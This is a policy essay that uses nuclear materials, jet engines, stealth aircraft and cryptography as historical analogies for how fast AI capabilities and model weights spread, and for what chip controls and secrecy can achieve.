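*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a strategy for AI that draws heavily on nuclear history. Governments would treat advanced AI chips the way they treat enriched uranium. Sellers would need licences that name the recipient of each chip, and officials would inspect data centres. Software built into the chips would report their approximate location and shut them down if someone moved them to a forbidden country. The plan is meant to keep large numbers of chips away from terrorists and small hostile states, not to stop a superpower from building advanced AI.

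AI chips resemble fissile material in several ways. They are physical objects, they are very hard to make, and only a few companies can make the best ones. Quantity also matters. Hendrycks and colleagues report a correlation of over 95% between the compute used to train a model and its scores on standard tests, and they compare this to how more fissile material gives a weapon a larger yield. Chips may even be easier to control in one respect, since a manufacturer can build a lock into a chip but not into uranium.

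Klyman and Piliero had rejected the broader analogy between AI and nuclear technology a year before this plan. They accept that both technologies depend on scarce physical inputs and that the United States and China control more than two-thirds of the world's compute, but they object to almost everything else in the comparison. A country can run a nuclear power station without making bomb-grade material, but an AI system that helps a chemist design a drug might also help a terrorist make a nerve agent. Private companies also lead AI development, having built 51 notable models in 2023 while governments built two.

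The line between peaceful and military uses of nuclear technology is not entirely clean. As Robichaud explains in Asterisk, the Non-Proliferation Treaty leaves room for countries to enrich uranium and reprocess fuel for peaceful purposes, which can bring them close to a weapon without breaking the rules. Still, an inspector who finds bomb-grade uranium in an undeclared plant has good reason for alarm, but would learn little from finding ten thousand AI chips about what their owner does with them.

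Chip controls also weaken over time in a way that controls on fissile material don't. Physics sets a minimum amount of material for a bomb. No such fixed minimum is known for an AI capability, and as training gets more efficient, a group with too few chips to reproduce a model this year may have enough in a few years. Controls can lengthen that wait, but we can't estimate by how much from the nuclear record.

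### Once the weights exist

AI models are much cheaper to copy than nuclear weapons, so the comparison fails on this point. A country that builds nuclear weapons pays for plants to make fissile material, and then for the material in each bomb. A second country must build its own plants or persuade the first to part with some of its material. The developer of an AI model pays to train it once, after which copying the weights costs almost nothing. Anyone else who obtains the file pays only for copying it and for the hardware to run it.

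Stealing AI model weights also differs from stealing nuclear material or designs. Officials measure fissile material before and after each shipment, so a missing quantity can reveal a theft, but copying weights leaves the original in place. The Soviet Union still needed four years of work to build a bomb after receiving Fuchs's documents, whereas a spy who stole a file of weights would have the finished product.

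The spread of AI model weights is also much harder to reverse than the spread of nuclear weapons. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine inherited nuclear weapons when the Soviet Union collapsed, and gave them up in return for economic and security assistance. A government that handed over a set of weights could still keep a copy, and inspectors could not reliably confirm that it had not.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe publicly released weights as irreversibly proliferated, and they propose an international ban on releasing models with the skills of an expert virologist. They also want companies to protect weights from terrorists and from employees who might leak them, though they consider it implausible that companies could keep weights from the most capable states. Chip controls would still limit how many copies a thief could run, but the rest of the plan depends on nobody publishing or leaking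 the weights. Hendrycks and colleagues present nonproliferation as a way to gain time for other defences, such as more resilient infrastructure and stocks of protective equipment.

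## Jet engines

Nearly every country uses jet engines, but very few can build one for a modern fighter. Business Standard's *An unfinished mission* (2026) lists five: the United States, Britain, France, Russia and, most recently, China. Copying was once much easier. In the 1940s, the United States and the Soviet Union each took at most a few years to copy a British engine. China took nearly three decades to copy another British engine, starting in the 1970s. India has worked on its own design since 1989 but has not put it into a fighter.

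### Copying an engine in the 1940s

A jet engine compresses air, burns fuel in it and lets the hot gas rush out of the back. On its way out, the gas spins a turbine, a wheel of blades that drives the compressor. Two men in their twenties developed such engines separately. Frank Whittle, a British air force officer, applied for a patent in January 1930, and Hans von Ohain, a German physics student, received one in 1934, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Great Jet Engine Race . . . And How We Lost*. A German jet flew in August 1939 and a British one in May 1941.

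The American general Hap Arnold saw Whittle's engine in April 1941 and arranged for General Electric (GE) to build it. Britain sent drawings and two engines. According to GE Aerospace, GE ran its own version, the I-A, on 18 April 1942, about six months after the drawings arrived. Gorham (2019), in *Testing... Testing... 1, 2, 3*, puts the run seven months after the government's decision to build a jet engine. The first American jet aircraft flew in October 1942.

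GE was unusually well prepared to copy Whittle's engine. It already made turbosuperchargers for thousands of aircraft. These use a turbine and compressor to boost piston engines, and Whittle's engine had a similar layout. GE's engineers knew enough to improve the design as they copied it, with a sturdier compressor wheel, an automatic control system and better alloys for the turbine blades.

The Soviet Union had much less help. In the spring of 1946 it ordered Nene and Derwent engines from Rolls-Royce without warning, and the British government, which was short of money, agreed to sell. Britain had already taken the engines off its secret list. Hansard (1951), the record of debates in Parliament, reports the sale of 25 Nenes and 30 Derwents, though a later minister spoke of 35 Nenes. The foreign secretary, Ernest Bevin, had warned that the Soviet Union might produce copies in only three to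 five years.

Accounts differ on whether the Soviet Union beat that estimate. According to Smithsonian magazine's *The Comet Affair*, the first MiG-15 fighters had exact copies of the Nene 18 months after the first shipment. According to the British government, as reported in Flight International, a MiG-15 prototype was using a Rolls-Royce Nene in July 1948, and Soviet factories were making a nearly exact copy in quantity by October 1949, about three and a half years after the order.

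The sale probably saved the Soviet Union less time than this suggests. British officials estimated that Britain had been five years ahead in 1946 and that the sale had cut its lead by about two years. In 1954 the Soviet Union displayed large bombers with powerful jet engines of a different type. According to Smithsonian magazine, this proved that it had not needed foreign engines to develop its own. A 1985 CIA assessment similarly estimated that stolen Western technology saved up to two years on Soviet weapons projects at an advanced stage and up to five years on earlier ones, according to *The Role of Technology Transfers in China's Defense Technological and Industrial Development* (Cheung, Lucyshyn and Rigilano, 2019).

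### What a modern turbine blade must withstand

An engine of a given size can produce more thrust if the gas entering its turbine is hotter. In the Kaveri, India's fighter engine, the turbine runs at more than 1,400°C, according to The Week's *The Kaveri programme has moved on to stealth from jet* (2025). The nickel alloys in turbine blades begin to melt at roughly 1,300°C. The blades also spin thousands of times a minute, so each one pulls on its root with a force of tonnes. Hot metal under such a load slowly stretches, a process called creep, and repeated heating and cooling can crack it.

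Designers keep the blade from melting by sending cooler air from the compressor through narrow channels inside it. The air leaves through tiny holes and spreads over the surface, where a thin ceramic coating gives further protection. The metal also has to resist creep. Ordinary metal consists of many small crystals, and at high temperatures it tends to slide and crack along the boundaries between them. The best blades are therefore single crystals, which have no such boundaries.

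To make a single-crystal turbine blade, a foundry forms a wax model of the blade around a ceramic core in the shape of the cooling channels. Workers coat the wax in more ceramic, melt it out and pour in molten alloy. They then lower the mould slowly out of the furnace so that the metal solidifies from the bottom up. A narrow spiral passage at the bottom blocks all but one of the growing crystals, and that one fills the mould. Finally, chemicals dissolve the core. The blade may have to be scrapped if a slightly wrong temperature or speed lets a second crystal form, or if the core shifts and leaves a wall too thin.

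Someone who owns a finished blade can measure it, cut it open and analyse the alloy, but cannot learn from it the furnace settings, the recipe for the mould or the mistakes the foundry learned to avoid. Foundry staff learn these by making many blades and seeing which ones fail. The same is true of whole engines. An engineer who has spent 27 years on the Kaveri and its derivatives told The Week that the team had understood the machine's "language" only in the last few years.

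Testing is a further obstacle for followers, because an engine must almost never fail. Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli point out in The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* that even a 0.1% probability of failure is too high for a single-engine fighter. Finding rare faults requires running the engine for thousands of hours, some in chambers that simulate high altitude and some on flying test beds, which are aircraft that carry an experimental engine.

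### China's copy of the Spey

China tested the idea that a few samples are enough to copy an engine. In 1975 the Xian Aero-Engine Company bought a licence to produce the Rolls-Royce Spey Mk 202, a fighter engine from the 1960s. It got machine tools and test equipment and sent 400 engineers and workers to Britain for short courses. But it agreed to assemble only ten engines, six of them from Rolls-Royce kits. It planned to take samples apart, study them in detail and then make copies independently.

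Rolls-Royce's advisers were baffled. They said engineers learn to make an engine by producing it in series, and a run of ten gave them little practice. Xian also kept the advisers out of its production facilities, and its staff visited them in their hotels to ask questions instead. Cheung and colleagues call the strategy a major failure. In 1996 the two companies set up a joint factory for engine parts, including turbine blades for civilian aircraft. China certified its version of the Spey, the WS-9, in 2003, 28 years after the licence, and began series production in the late 2000s, when the design was four decades old.

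The difficulty of the engine explains only part of this delay. China's leaders prioritised nuclear weapons and missiles, the Cultural Revolution disrupted the industry, and military budgets shrank in the 1980s. An earlier Chinese engine, the WP-6, received 150 million yuan over 20 years, about 5% of what a comparable Western programme cost.

A comparison within China avoids some of these problems. In the 1990s Russia agreed to let China assemble 200 Su-27 fighters from kits. Lewis (2014) told an American government commission, in *Factors influencing the advancement of China's military technology*, that about halfway through, China revealed the J-11, which looked exactly like the Su-27. China could now reproduce the airframe, but it still bought large numbers of Russian AL-31 engines for its fighters. It had access to the whole aircraft, yet found the engine much harder to copy than the rest.

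### The WS-10 and WS-15

China developed the WS-10 to end this dependence on Russia. Accounts usually say that the programme began in the late 1980s and that work on its more powerful successor, the WS-15, began in the 1990s. Both dates are approximate because China developed the engines in secret. According to Business Standard, China achieved reliable fighter engines only in the later 2010s, which means the WS-10 took about 30 years to develop.

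Money and espionage did not remove the delay. China has invested $42 billion in aircraft engines, according to The Week. In 2022, an American court sentenced Yanjun Xu, a Chinese intelligence officer, to 20 years in prison for trying to steal engine technology from GE Aviation. Lewis argues that stolen records can be very useful because they show how earlier engineers changed designs and solved production problems, but that they are more useful to a country whose people have the training and factory experience to understand them. In 2014, he noted that China was still struggling to build modern jet engines.

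The WS-10 has since succeeded. China's J-20 stealth fighter first used Russian engines, and a version with Chinese engines debuted publicly in 2021, according to Li (2026), in *China's state media gives key details on China's upgraded J-20A, J-20S stealth*. The WS-10C then became the main engine for production aircraft.

The WS-15's status is less clear. Its reported thrust target is about 178 kilonewtons (kN), compared with 142 to 156 kN for the strongest versions of the WS-10. A J-20A prototype reportedly flew with two WS-15s in 2023, and China officially unveiled the J-20A in September 2025. But two J-20As at a rehearsal for the Zhuhai air show on 4 December 2026 still had WS-10s. Newdick (2026), in *China's Upgraded J-20A Stealth Fighter Makes Its Zhuhai Debut*, suggests that the WS-15 may still be in development or have problems, or that China may consider the latest WS-10 good enough.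 Nobody outside China seems to know how many WS-15s are in service.

### India's Kaveri

India's programme has much better public records, thanks largely to a state audit, the Comptroller and Auditor General of India's *Report No. 16 of 2010-11 (Air Force and Navy)*. The government approved the Kaveri engine in March 1989 to power the Tejas, a light fighter, and expected to finish in December 1996. The Gas Turbine Research Establishment (GTRE), a state laboratory, had previously developed only one experimental engine and had to nearly double its trained staff.

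GTRE ran a complete Kaveri engine in September 1995, about three years late. Making it fit for a fighter took far longer. Compressor blades failed in June 2000. The first Kaveri weighed 1,424 kg, but the Tejas needed an engine of no more than 1,100 kg, and in January 2009 the Kaveri was still 135 kg too heavy. By August 2009 GTRE had not frozen the design of the turbine blades or completed a single high-altitude test, which it had planned for 1994. The original plan had left out altitude testing and flying test beds, and GTRE added them only when the air force insisted.

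The defence ministry told the auditors that no foreign engine maker would share its development experience because they all saw GTRE as a competitor, although the French company Snecma had proposed joint development in 2001. GTRE refused that offer because accepting would have meant abandoning its own work, but seven years later it asked Snecma for a joint venture.

India separated the Kaveri engine program from the Tejas fighter program in September 2008, but GTRE kept developing the engine. By 2021 it had built nine complete engines and four engine cores, run them for a total of 3,217 hours, and finished the altitude and flight tests, according to the Indian Ministry of Defence's *Development of Kaveri Engine* (2021). The engine still lacked the thrust that the Tejas needed. In 2025 GTRE was preparing a version to power a stealth drone. This version had no afterburner, the part that burns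 extra fuel in the exhaust for more thrust.

In August 2026 GTRE was also working on Kaveri 2.0, which has a redesigned core, single-crystal turbine blades and a target thrust of at least 90 kN (*Kaveri engine 2.0 for mid-life upgrade of IAF fighter jets?*, The Week, 2026). India also wants a foreign partner for a 120 kN engine to power a later version of its planned stealth fighter. Rolls-Royce and Safran, as Snecma is now called, are competing for the work, and both promise to transfer the technology. Pasricha (2026) concludes in *Rolls-Royce, Safran vie for India's next-generation fighter engine* that, despite decades of effort, India still has no engine of its own that can power a frontline fighter.

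Lack of money explains part of this record. The Kaveri has cost about $239 million, while the Eurofighter Typhoon's engine cost $1.6 billion to develop. With more money, GTRE could have built test facilities and more prototypes, and would probably have learned faster, but China spent far more and still needed decades.

### Why the lag grew

| Follower's engine | What the follower had | Start | Result |
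|---|---|---|---|
| GE I-A | Drawings, two engines and British cooperation | 1941 | Ran in 1942 |
| Soviet copy of the Nene | Purchased engines | 1946 | In mass production by 1949 |
| Chinese WS-9 | Licence, tools, training and sample engines | 1975 | Certified in 2003 |
| Chinese WS-10 | Access to Russian engines | Late 1980s | Reliable by the late 2010s |
| Indian Kaveri | Experience with one experimental engine | 1989 | Not in a fighter by 2026 |

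These times don't all measure the same thing. GE's is the time to a first test run, a stage the Kaveri reached in six years. GE and the Soviet engine industry were also much stronger in the 1940s than their Chinese and Indian counterparts were decades later. The table therefore can't show how much of the increase came from the technology itself.

There is good reason to think that much of it did. In 1941 the leaders had only a few years of experience with jet engines, and companies that made piston engines already had many of the necessary skills. With each later generation of engines, the makers learned more about alloys and casting methods and gathered more test results. A newcomer in 1989 had to acquire several decades of this knowledge while the leaders continued to improve.

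Established makers did not face the same barrier. They could license each other's engines, as two American companies did with British ones early in the jet age. Around 1990 the National Academies, which advise the American government, found that much know-how spread rapidly within the aircraft industry through sales, patents, licences, publications and competing research. The long lags apply mainly to outsiders, so a forecaster should ask whether a follower already makes something similar.

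The lag also depends on whether the follower is copying a fixed design or trying to match the latest one. A given design usually becomes easier to copy with age, as Gilli and Gilli accept even though they argue that advanced weapons are hard to imitate. Copying the Nene would be much easier for India today than it was for the Soviet Union in 1946. Newcomers, however, now take longer to match the best engine of the day after another country first builds it. In AI, likewise, the time needed to reproduce last year's model could fall while newcomers take longer to match each new leading model.

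AI developers also have unpublished know-how, such as how to choose training data and rescue a failing training run. So far, this has not kept well-funded rivals years behind, let alone decades. One likely reason is that a developer can test many ideas on small models in days, whereas an engine maker may have to cast new blades and run them for hundreds of hours.

### Engines wear out and weights do not

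A country can capture or buy a jet engine without being able to make more. The Soviet Union's 25 Nene engines could have powered 25 MiG-15s, but by 1950 its factories were building more than 200 of these fighters a month, so it had to learn to make the engine. A country that can't make its own engines must keep buying them, and its supplier can hold up deliveries. Late engines from GE were one of the main reasons for delays in producing India's Tejas fighter.

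An AI model's weights never wear out, and anyone who has them can copy them. Using them requires none of the knowledge that China lacked after taking the Spey engine apart, so the decades China spent are not a basis for estimating how long someone who copied weights would have to wait to use them.

Jet engines are more relevant to what someone who copies an AI model can do next. With the weights, the copier can see the model's structure and train it further for particular tasks, but the weights don't contain the data or methods used to produce them. When the original developer releases a better model, the copier has to obtain that one too or learn to train its own. The copied model may help the copier learn by writing code and suggesting experiments, whereas a captured jet engine couldn't help engineers in this way.

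## Stealth aircraft

Stealth aircraft reflect so little of a radar's signal back to it that defenders detect them late or not at all. The United States put the first one into service in 1983. China became the second country to field one more than thirty years later, even though a Soviet physicist had published an important part of the theory in 1962 and Chinese hackers had stolen American designs. Countries that copied jet engines often had a finished machine to take apart. With stealth, followers also had published theory and stolen designs, so the case is better evidence of how much written information helps.

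### How to shrink a radar echo

A radar sends out radio waves and detects the echo from whatever they hit. An aircraft's radar cross-section, σ, measures the strength of its echo. The waves spread out on the way to the aircraft and the echo spreads out on the way back, each weakening with the square of the distance R, so the power that returns to the radar is proportional to σ/R⁴. Because a radar needs some minimum power to detect an aircraft, its maximum detection distance is proportional to the fourth root of σ.

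Modest reductions in an aircraft's radar cross-section achieve little. Reducing it to a tenth shortens the detection distance by only 44%. The American stealth programme, which began in 1974, aimed to reduce the detection distance to a tenth. *Lessons from Stealth for Emerging Technologies* (Westwick, 2021) reports that this meant reducing the cross-section to one ten-thousandth.

Most of the reduction in radar echo comes from the aircraft's shape. A flat surface reflects radio waves like a mirror, sending them straight back to the radar only if it faces the radar squarely. The F-117, the first stealth aircraft, is made of flat panels angled so that none is likely to do so, as Smithsonian Magazine's *The Science of Stealth* describes. Coatings that absorb radio waves weaken the echo further.

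Waves also scatter from edges, and this scattering is harder to calculate. Radio waves create electric currents in an aircraft's skin, and these currents produce the echo. According to IEEE's *Physical theory of diffraction*, the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev found a way to account for the irregular currents near edges, which an older method had left out.

### Why the theory did not give the Soviet Union the first stealth aircraft

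Ufimtsev published this work in 1962, and the Soviet military ignored it. A US Air Force unit translated it in 1971. Denys Overholser, an engineer at Lockheed's advanced projects division, Skunk Works, read the translation and wrote a computer program called Echo 1, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Denys Overholser, Stealth Pioneer Whose Work Led to the F-117*. The program treated an aircraft as a set of flat pieces, calculated the radar echo from groups of them, and added up the results. This let Lockheed compare shapes without building each one and testing it with radar.

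The theory was only one of several things Lockheed needed. Sandboxx's *The birth of stealth* points out that American companies had been working on shapes with small radar echoes since at least 1957. Westwick adds that the United States had funded research on radar scattering since the 1950s, and that computers were becoming cheap and powerful enough for the calculations. The F-117's shape made it unstable, so it needed computers to adjust its controls faster than a pilot could. NASA and the US Air Force had spent over a decade developing such control systems.

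The United States also had a strong motive to develop stealth aircraft, because Soviet-made air defences had destroyed many of Israel's American-made aircraft in 1973. The Soviet Union probably had less reason to look for ways to evade radar, since its own radar-based defences worked well.

Even at Lockheed's Skunk Works, the founder, Kelly Johnson, resisted the idea because he thought aerodynamics should determine an aircraft's shape. Lockheed made progress only after managers put radar specialists in charge. Its competitor, Northrop, gave aerodynamics specialists more influence and lost the contest that led to the F-117. The published theory was therefore useful mainly to an organisation that already had the other technologies and was willing to build an aircraft around the theory.

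### How far behind the followers were

The table gives lags behind both the first stealth aircraft and the F-22, the first stealth fighter built for air combat.

| Aircraft | Country | First flight | Entered service | Years behind the F-117 (flight / service) | Years behind the F-22 (flight / service) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F-117 | United States | 1981 | 1983 | – | – |
| B-2 bomber | United States | 1989 | 1997 | – | – |
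| F-22 | United States | 1997 | 2005 | – | – |
| Su-57 | Russia | 2010 | 2020 | 29 / 37 | 13 / 15 |
| J-20 | China | 2011 | 2017 | 30 / 34 | 14 / 12 |
| J-35 | China | 2021 | about 2025 | 40 / 42 | 24 / 20 |

Some of these dates are debatable. The Diplomat puts the F-117's entry into service at 1987, and some sources put the J-20's at late 2016. A demonstrator for the F-22 flew in 1990, and counting from that flight, the J-20's lag in first flights is 21 years. The J-35 is China's second stealth fighter, so its lag is weak evidence of when China became able to build one. The B-2 has no known foreign counterpart in service, 29 years after it entered service.

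China's lag is 34 years if counted from the F-117 and 12 if counted from the F-22. The longer lag is the time it took a second country to get any stealth aircraft. The shorter one is the time it took a second country to get a stealth fighter of roughly the F-22's type, though not necessarily one as good.

### Why complexity might slow imitation

*Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019), the best-known explanation for these lags, argues that weapons have become too complex for followers to catch up cheaply. Many scholars of international relations had assumed that followers could do so by using the leader's research and avoiding the leader's mistakes. Gilli and Gilli accept that this was often true around 1900, when weapons were simpler.

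A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. The F-4 fighter of 1958 had 1,000 lines of software, while the F-22 has 1.7 million. Every added component can interfere with the others. Since n components form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, a thousand times as many components make about a million times as many pairs. In most pairs, the components never affect each other, but engineers have to find the pairs in which they do. Even three screw heads that stick out by less than an eighth of an inch can spoil a stealth aircraft's small radar echo.

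According to Gilli and Gilli, complexity first raises the cost of entry. A follower needs specialised laboratories, test facilities, machine tools and staff before it can use foreign designs, and its civilian industries no longer supply them. During the First World War, the carmaker Rolls-Royce delivered a very good aircraft engine within a year of entering that business. Decades later, a spy ring gave the Soviet Union information on how the US Navy made its quiet submarine propellers, but Soviet milling machines were not accurate enough to make such propellers.

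Complexity also makes more of the know-how tacit and spreads it among more people. A team of 50 engineers designed the F-117, whereas more than 6,000 worked on the later F-35. One defector can therefore supply only a small part of what a follower needs. Even the original maker can lose its know-how. The United States spent ten years and over $90 million relearning how to make Fogbank, a material for nuclear warheads, because it had kept few records and nearly all the experienced staff had left.

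If this is right, stolen documents should help less than one would expect from their volume. Gilli and Gilli report that Chinese hackers took about 50 terabytes of data from Pentagon servers in 2007, 2009 and 2011, including designs of stealth fighters. China also hired former employees of Western aerospace organisations and obtained an F-117 that crashed in Serbia in 1999. In an interview with Gady, Mauro Gilli said having foreign designs is much better than not having them. But the designs may be incomplete or out of date, or may not explain how to make a material or fit the parts together.

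We can't tell from this evidence how much time the theft saved, because nobody knows how long China would have taken without it. China began work on the J-20 in the late 1990s and flew it in January 2011, so much of the stolen data arrived too late to influence the basic design. The CIA estimated that stolen technology saved the Soviet Union up to five years on new weapons projects, which is compatible with Gilli and Gilli's argument. Saving five years is valuable, but a follower would still face a project lasting decades.

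### The Dreadnought and the J-20

Gilli and Gilli test their argument by comparing two attempts at imitation. In 1906 Britain commissioned HMS Dreadnought, a battleship that made all earlier ones obsolete. Germany had little more than a decade of experience building warships, and the head of its navy, Alfred von Tirpitz, had obstructed research on the turbines such a ship needed. Germany still copied the Dreadnought within three to five years.

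German companies could adapt what they already knew. The steelmaker Krupp's six-inch armour was about as effective as eight inches of British armour, and the chemical industry supplied better propellant for the guns. By 1910 or 1911, even companies without foreign partners were making modern turbines. At the Battle of Jutland in 1916, 2.3% of German shells hit, compared with 2.45% of British ones.

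China had advantages that Germany lacked, including much faster economic growth, foreign investment and far more stolen information. Yet Gilli and Gilli judged China's J-20 inferior to the F-22. They argued that its engines were too weak, that the small wings near its nose increase its radar echo from the front, and that features on its sides and rear also increase its echo. Because Chinese media had reported problems with its flight-control software, they inferred that its sensors and the software that combines their data, which is harder to write, were probably poor.

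Imitation seems to have saved China little time. The F-22 entered service about twenty years after its project began, and the J-20 took about as long. In Mansfield's sample of commercial products, imitators took 70% as long as innovators on average. The cost savings are less clear. Gilli and Gilli cite estimates of $100 million to $120 million for each J-20 and $143 million for each F-22. They put the saving at 14 to 20%, but these estimates imply 16 to 30%. The estimates are also per aircraft, so they don't show how much China saved on research and development, where copying should help most.

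The comparison between the two countries is suggestive, but it can't isolate the effect of complexity. Germany already had first-rate steel and chemical industries in 1906, while China in the 1990s had built combat aircraft only from Soviet designs of the 1950s and 1960s. The standards of evidence also differ. We can judge German ships by how they performed in battle, but nobody has seen a J-20 fight an F-22, so Gilli and Gilli had to rely on the J-20's visible shape, anonymous sources and reports about parts of its software.

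### Objections to the argument

The article provoked a debate among political scientists. *Correspondence* (Horowitz, Pasandideh and colleagues, 2019) continued the debate in the same journal, where Gilli and Gilli replied to their two critics.

Mauro Gilli said in the interview with Gady that the most common objection was that a country with enough political will can find a way. He answered that some production skills take years of practice however much a government wants them, and gave China's expensive engine programme as an example. This is a good answer to the claim that money can buy a quick result, but a weaker one to the claim that a determined country will eventually succeed, which Gilli and Gilli do not deny.

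Robert Farley, a political scientist, objected that China was behind the United States in stealth but ahead of everyone else. Gilli and Gilli replied in The Diplomat that second place may be worth little. A stealth aircraft has to evade enemy radar, and radars keep improving, so a small defect can give it away. Their reply concerns who would win an air battle. China had still acquired much of the capability, which is often what a forecaster of diffusion wants to know.

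### What China has built since

China has since built J-20s in large numbers. It does not publish a total, so *How Many J-20 Mighty Dragon Fighters Does China Actually Have?* (Newdick, 2026) collects the main estimates. Western sources thought that China had built about 50 by the end of 2019. The International Institute for Strategic Studies counted at least 150 in front-line service in early 2023. Janes' *Special report* (2024) estimated that about 195 were in service and found that China had added more than 70 in 11 months.

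By late 2025, the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI) estimated that about 300 J-20s were in service and that China was building about 120 a year. In September 2025, The Aviationist (2025) reported that the analyst Andreas Rupprecht had identified the 300th J-20. At RUSI's rate, the total would have reached only about 400 by the middle of 2026, but Rupprecht believes that China had received about 500 by then. Either production has accelerated sharply or one of the estimates is wrong.

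On any of these estimates, China has more J-20s than the United States has F-22s. The US Air Force has 185 F-22s and assigns 143 of them to combat units. This comparison leaves out the F-35, which the United States also has in large numbers. Brigadier General Doug Wickert of the US Air Force predicted in 2025 that by 2027 China would have five modern stealth fighters for every three American ones stationed west of the International Date Line.

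Public evidence can't settle whether the J-20 performs as well as the F-22. Kenneth Wilsbach, then the head of the US Air Force in the Pacific, said in 2022 that the J-20 didn't worry him much, but also that the Air Force had had little chance to assess it. According to Janes, China claims that the latest version can cruise at supersonic speed and combine data from several sensors. *The myth of Russia and China's peer stealth threat* (2025), an opinion article in Asia Times, argues that Russia and China cannot know whether their aircraft are stealthy because they have no proven designs to test against. This goes too far, because China can measure an aircraft's radar echo on a test range, though it has less evidence of how its aircraft would perform against American radars in war.

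In *Is China Ahead of America in Next-Generation Unmanned Aircraft?*, Gilli and Gilli (2018) also warn that outsiders cannot judge an aircraft's radar cross-section from photographs, except by spotting obvious design mistakes. They think China's J-20 fighter has such mistakes. If they are right, simulations in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Radar Game* (1999) suggest how much this could matter. In a simulated low-level attack on a heavily defended city, an ordinary aircraft was exposed to missiles for 23 minutes, and one with a small radar echo from both front and rear for about 7. An aircraft that was stealthy only from the front did little better than the ordinary one. Stealth from other angles would matter less in a head-on encounter with another fighter.

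Gilli and Gilli's argument therefore explains fairly well why the first J-20 took so long, but it is a poor guide to what happened next. They wrote in 2019 that complexity would prevent China from quickly eroding American superiority, and within seven years China was building more than a hundred stealth fighters a year. A large fleet can erode a rival's advantage even if each aircraft is somewhat worse. Forecasters should separately estimate when a follower will first have a capability, when it will match the leader's quality, and when it will have the capability at scale.

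### Stolen plans and stolen weights

Hackers took 50 terabytes of data from the Pentagon, about 140 times the size of GPT-3's weights. To produce an aircraft, China still had to make the materials, build the factories, write software and fix whatever went wrong in test flights. Someone who steals a model's weights does not have to do any of this work.

Gilli and Gilli quote Ashton Carter, a former American defence secretary, and several coauthors, who wrote that "what cannot be written down can hardly be stolen". The skill of training an AI model may be just as hard to write down, but the result of that skill is a file that can be stolen.

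The low yield of espionage against stealth aircraft is therefore no reason to expect stealing weights to yield little. It is more relevant to the theft of research notes or training code, because the thief would still have to train a model. Even this comparison is imperfect, since training happens on computers and does not require a new factory for every part.

### Systems built around a model

Some of the argument about complexity still applies to AI, because many uses of AI require more than a model. Gilli and Gilli predict that countries will have to invest heavily in many disciplines, and learn by trial and error, to build AI into their weapons. Their 2018 article similarly argues that a Chinese stealth drone, even if it worked, would add little until the communications, data handling and maintenance around it reached the same standard, because a network performs only as well as its weakest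 part.

A country that copied a model to control such a drone would save the cost of training it. The country would still have to connect the model to sensors and flight controls, make the system work when an enemy jams its communications, and test it in the air. A rough forecast could take the longer of the time to obtain the weights and the time to build everything else, then add the time to make them work together. For a country without an advanced aircraft industry, building the rest of the system would probably take most of the time.

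This extra time can be short for a system made only of software. A hacking system, for example, needs a model and a program that lets the model run commands and see the results. The copier can often download such a program or have the model help write it. Errors also do less damage, since a failed attempt may waste only a few minutes of computing, while a failed test flight can destroy an aircraft and kill its pilot. Business systems fall in between, because a bank that downloads a model still has to connect it to its records and check that it handles them correctly.

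How useful a copied technology is also depends on whether it has to outperform an opponent's latest technology. A stealth aircraft becomes less useful when radars improve, and a copied hacking model may become less useful as defenders repair the weaknesses it can find. But a hacker can choose targets that haven't made the repairs, and a second-best model may be enough for those. Some other misuses, such as getting help to make a poison, don't require outperforming an opponent's technology.

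## Strong cryptography

Cryptography protects information by scrambling it so that only someone with the right key, usually a long secret number, can read it. Cryptography is strong if an eavesdropper cannot break it in any practical amount of time. Governments did nearly all the serious work on it until the 1970s, and it is now part of almost every phone and computer. A copied encryption program works as soon as someone runs it, so encryption software resembles AI weights more closely than engines or aircraft do.

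Outside researchers took three to six years to rediscover the main cryptographic methods that British intelligence had kept secret. A free encryption program later reached other countries within days of its release. But most web browsing was not encrypted until more than twenty years after the first encrypted web pages.

### Rediscovering a British secret

Sender and recipient once had to share a secret key before they could communicate securely. By the 1960s, managing all these keys was a serious burden for armed forces. James Ellis, who worked on the problem at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, traces the solution in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption* to a 1944 Bell Telephone report about secure phone calls. The recipient of a call would add noise to the line, so that an eavesdropper heard only the noise, and then subtract it. The two callers needed no shared secret, because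 the recipient took part in the encryption. In January 1970 Ellis proved that written messages could be encrypted on the same principle, but he had no practical method.

A colleague, Clifford Cocks, found one in November 1973. It is essentially the method now called RSA. The recipient picks two large prime numbers, P and Q, and publishes their product N along with another number, e. The recipient also calculates a secret number d, such that d × e leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by (P − 1)(Q − 1). To send a message M, which is also a number, the sender calculates

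C = Mᵉ mod N,

where "mod N" means the remainder after division by N. The recipient recovers the message as M = Cᵈ mod N. With P = 3, Q = 11, e = 3 and d = 7, for example, the message 4 becomes 4³ = 64, which leaves a remainder of 31 when divided by 33. Raising 31 to the seventh power and dividing by 33 leaves 4 again. An eavesdropper who could split N into P and Q could work out d, but this takes impractically long if the primes are big enough.

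Another colleague, Malcolm Williamson, found a way for two people to agree on a key over an open line. Both know a number x and a modulus q. One picks a secret number a and sends xᵃ mod q, and the other picks b and sends xᵇ mod q. Each then raises the number they received to the power of their own secret number, modulo q, so both end up with xᵃᵇ mod q, which an eavesdropper can't easily calculate.

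Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, at Stanford University, knew nothing of this work when they publicly proposed the same idea. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), then produced RSA. The table uses the dates of the documents that Ellis lists.

| Result | GCHQ report | Open publication | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption without a shared secret is possible | January 1970 | June 1976 | 6 years 5 months |
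| RSA, or a close variant | November 1973 | April 1977 | 3 years 4 months |
| Agreeing on a key over an open line | August 1976 | November 1976 | 3 months |

The last lag is too short, because Williamson wrote the method up long after thinking of it.

*Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast*, an American government profile, reports that GCHQ disclosed its work only in 1997. Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers* reports that Diffie accepted the claim of parallel invention. GCHQ kept its documents secret for almost 28 years, but outsiders had the main methods within seven. Even a developer that guards its files perfectly may have a capability to itself for only a few years.

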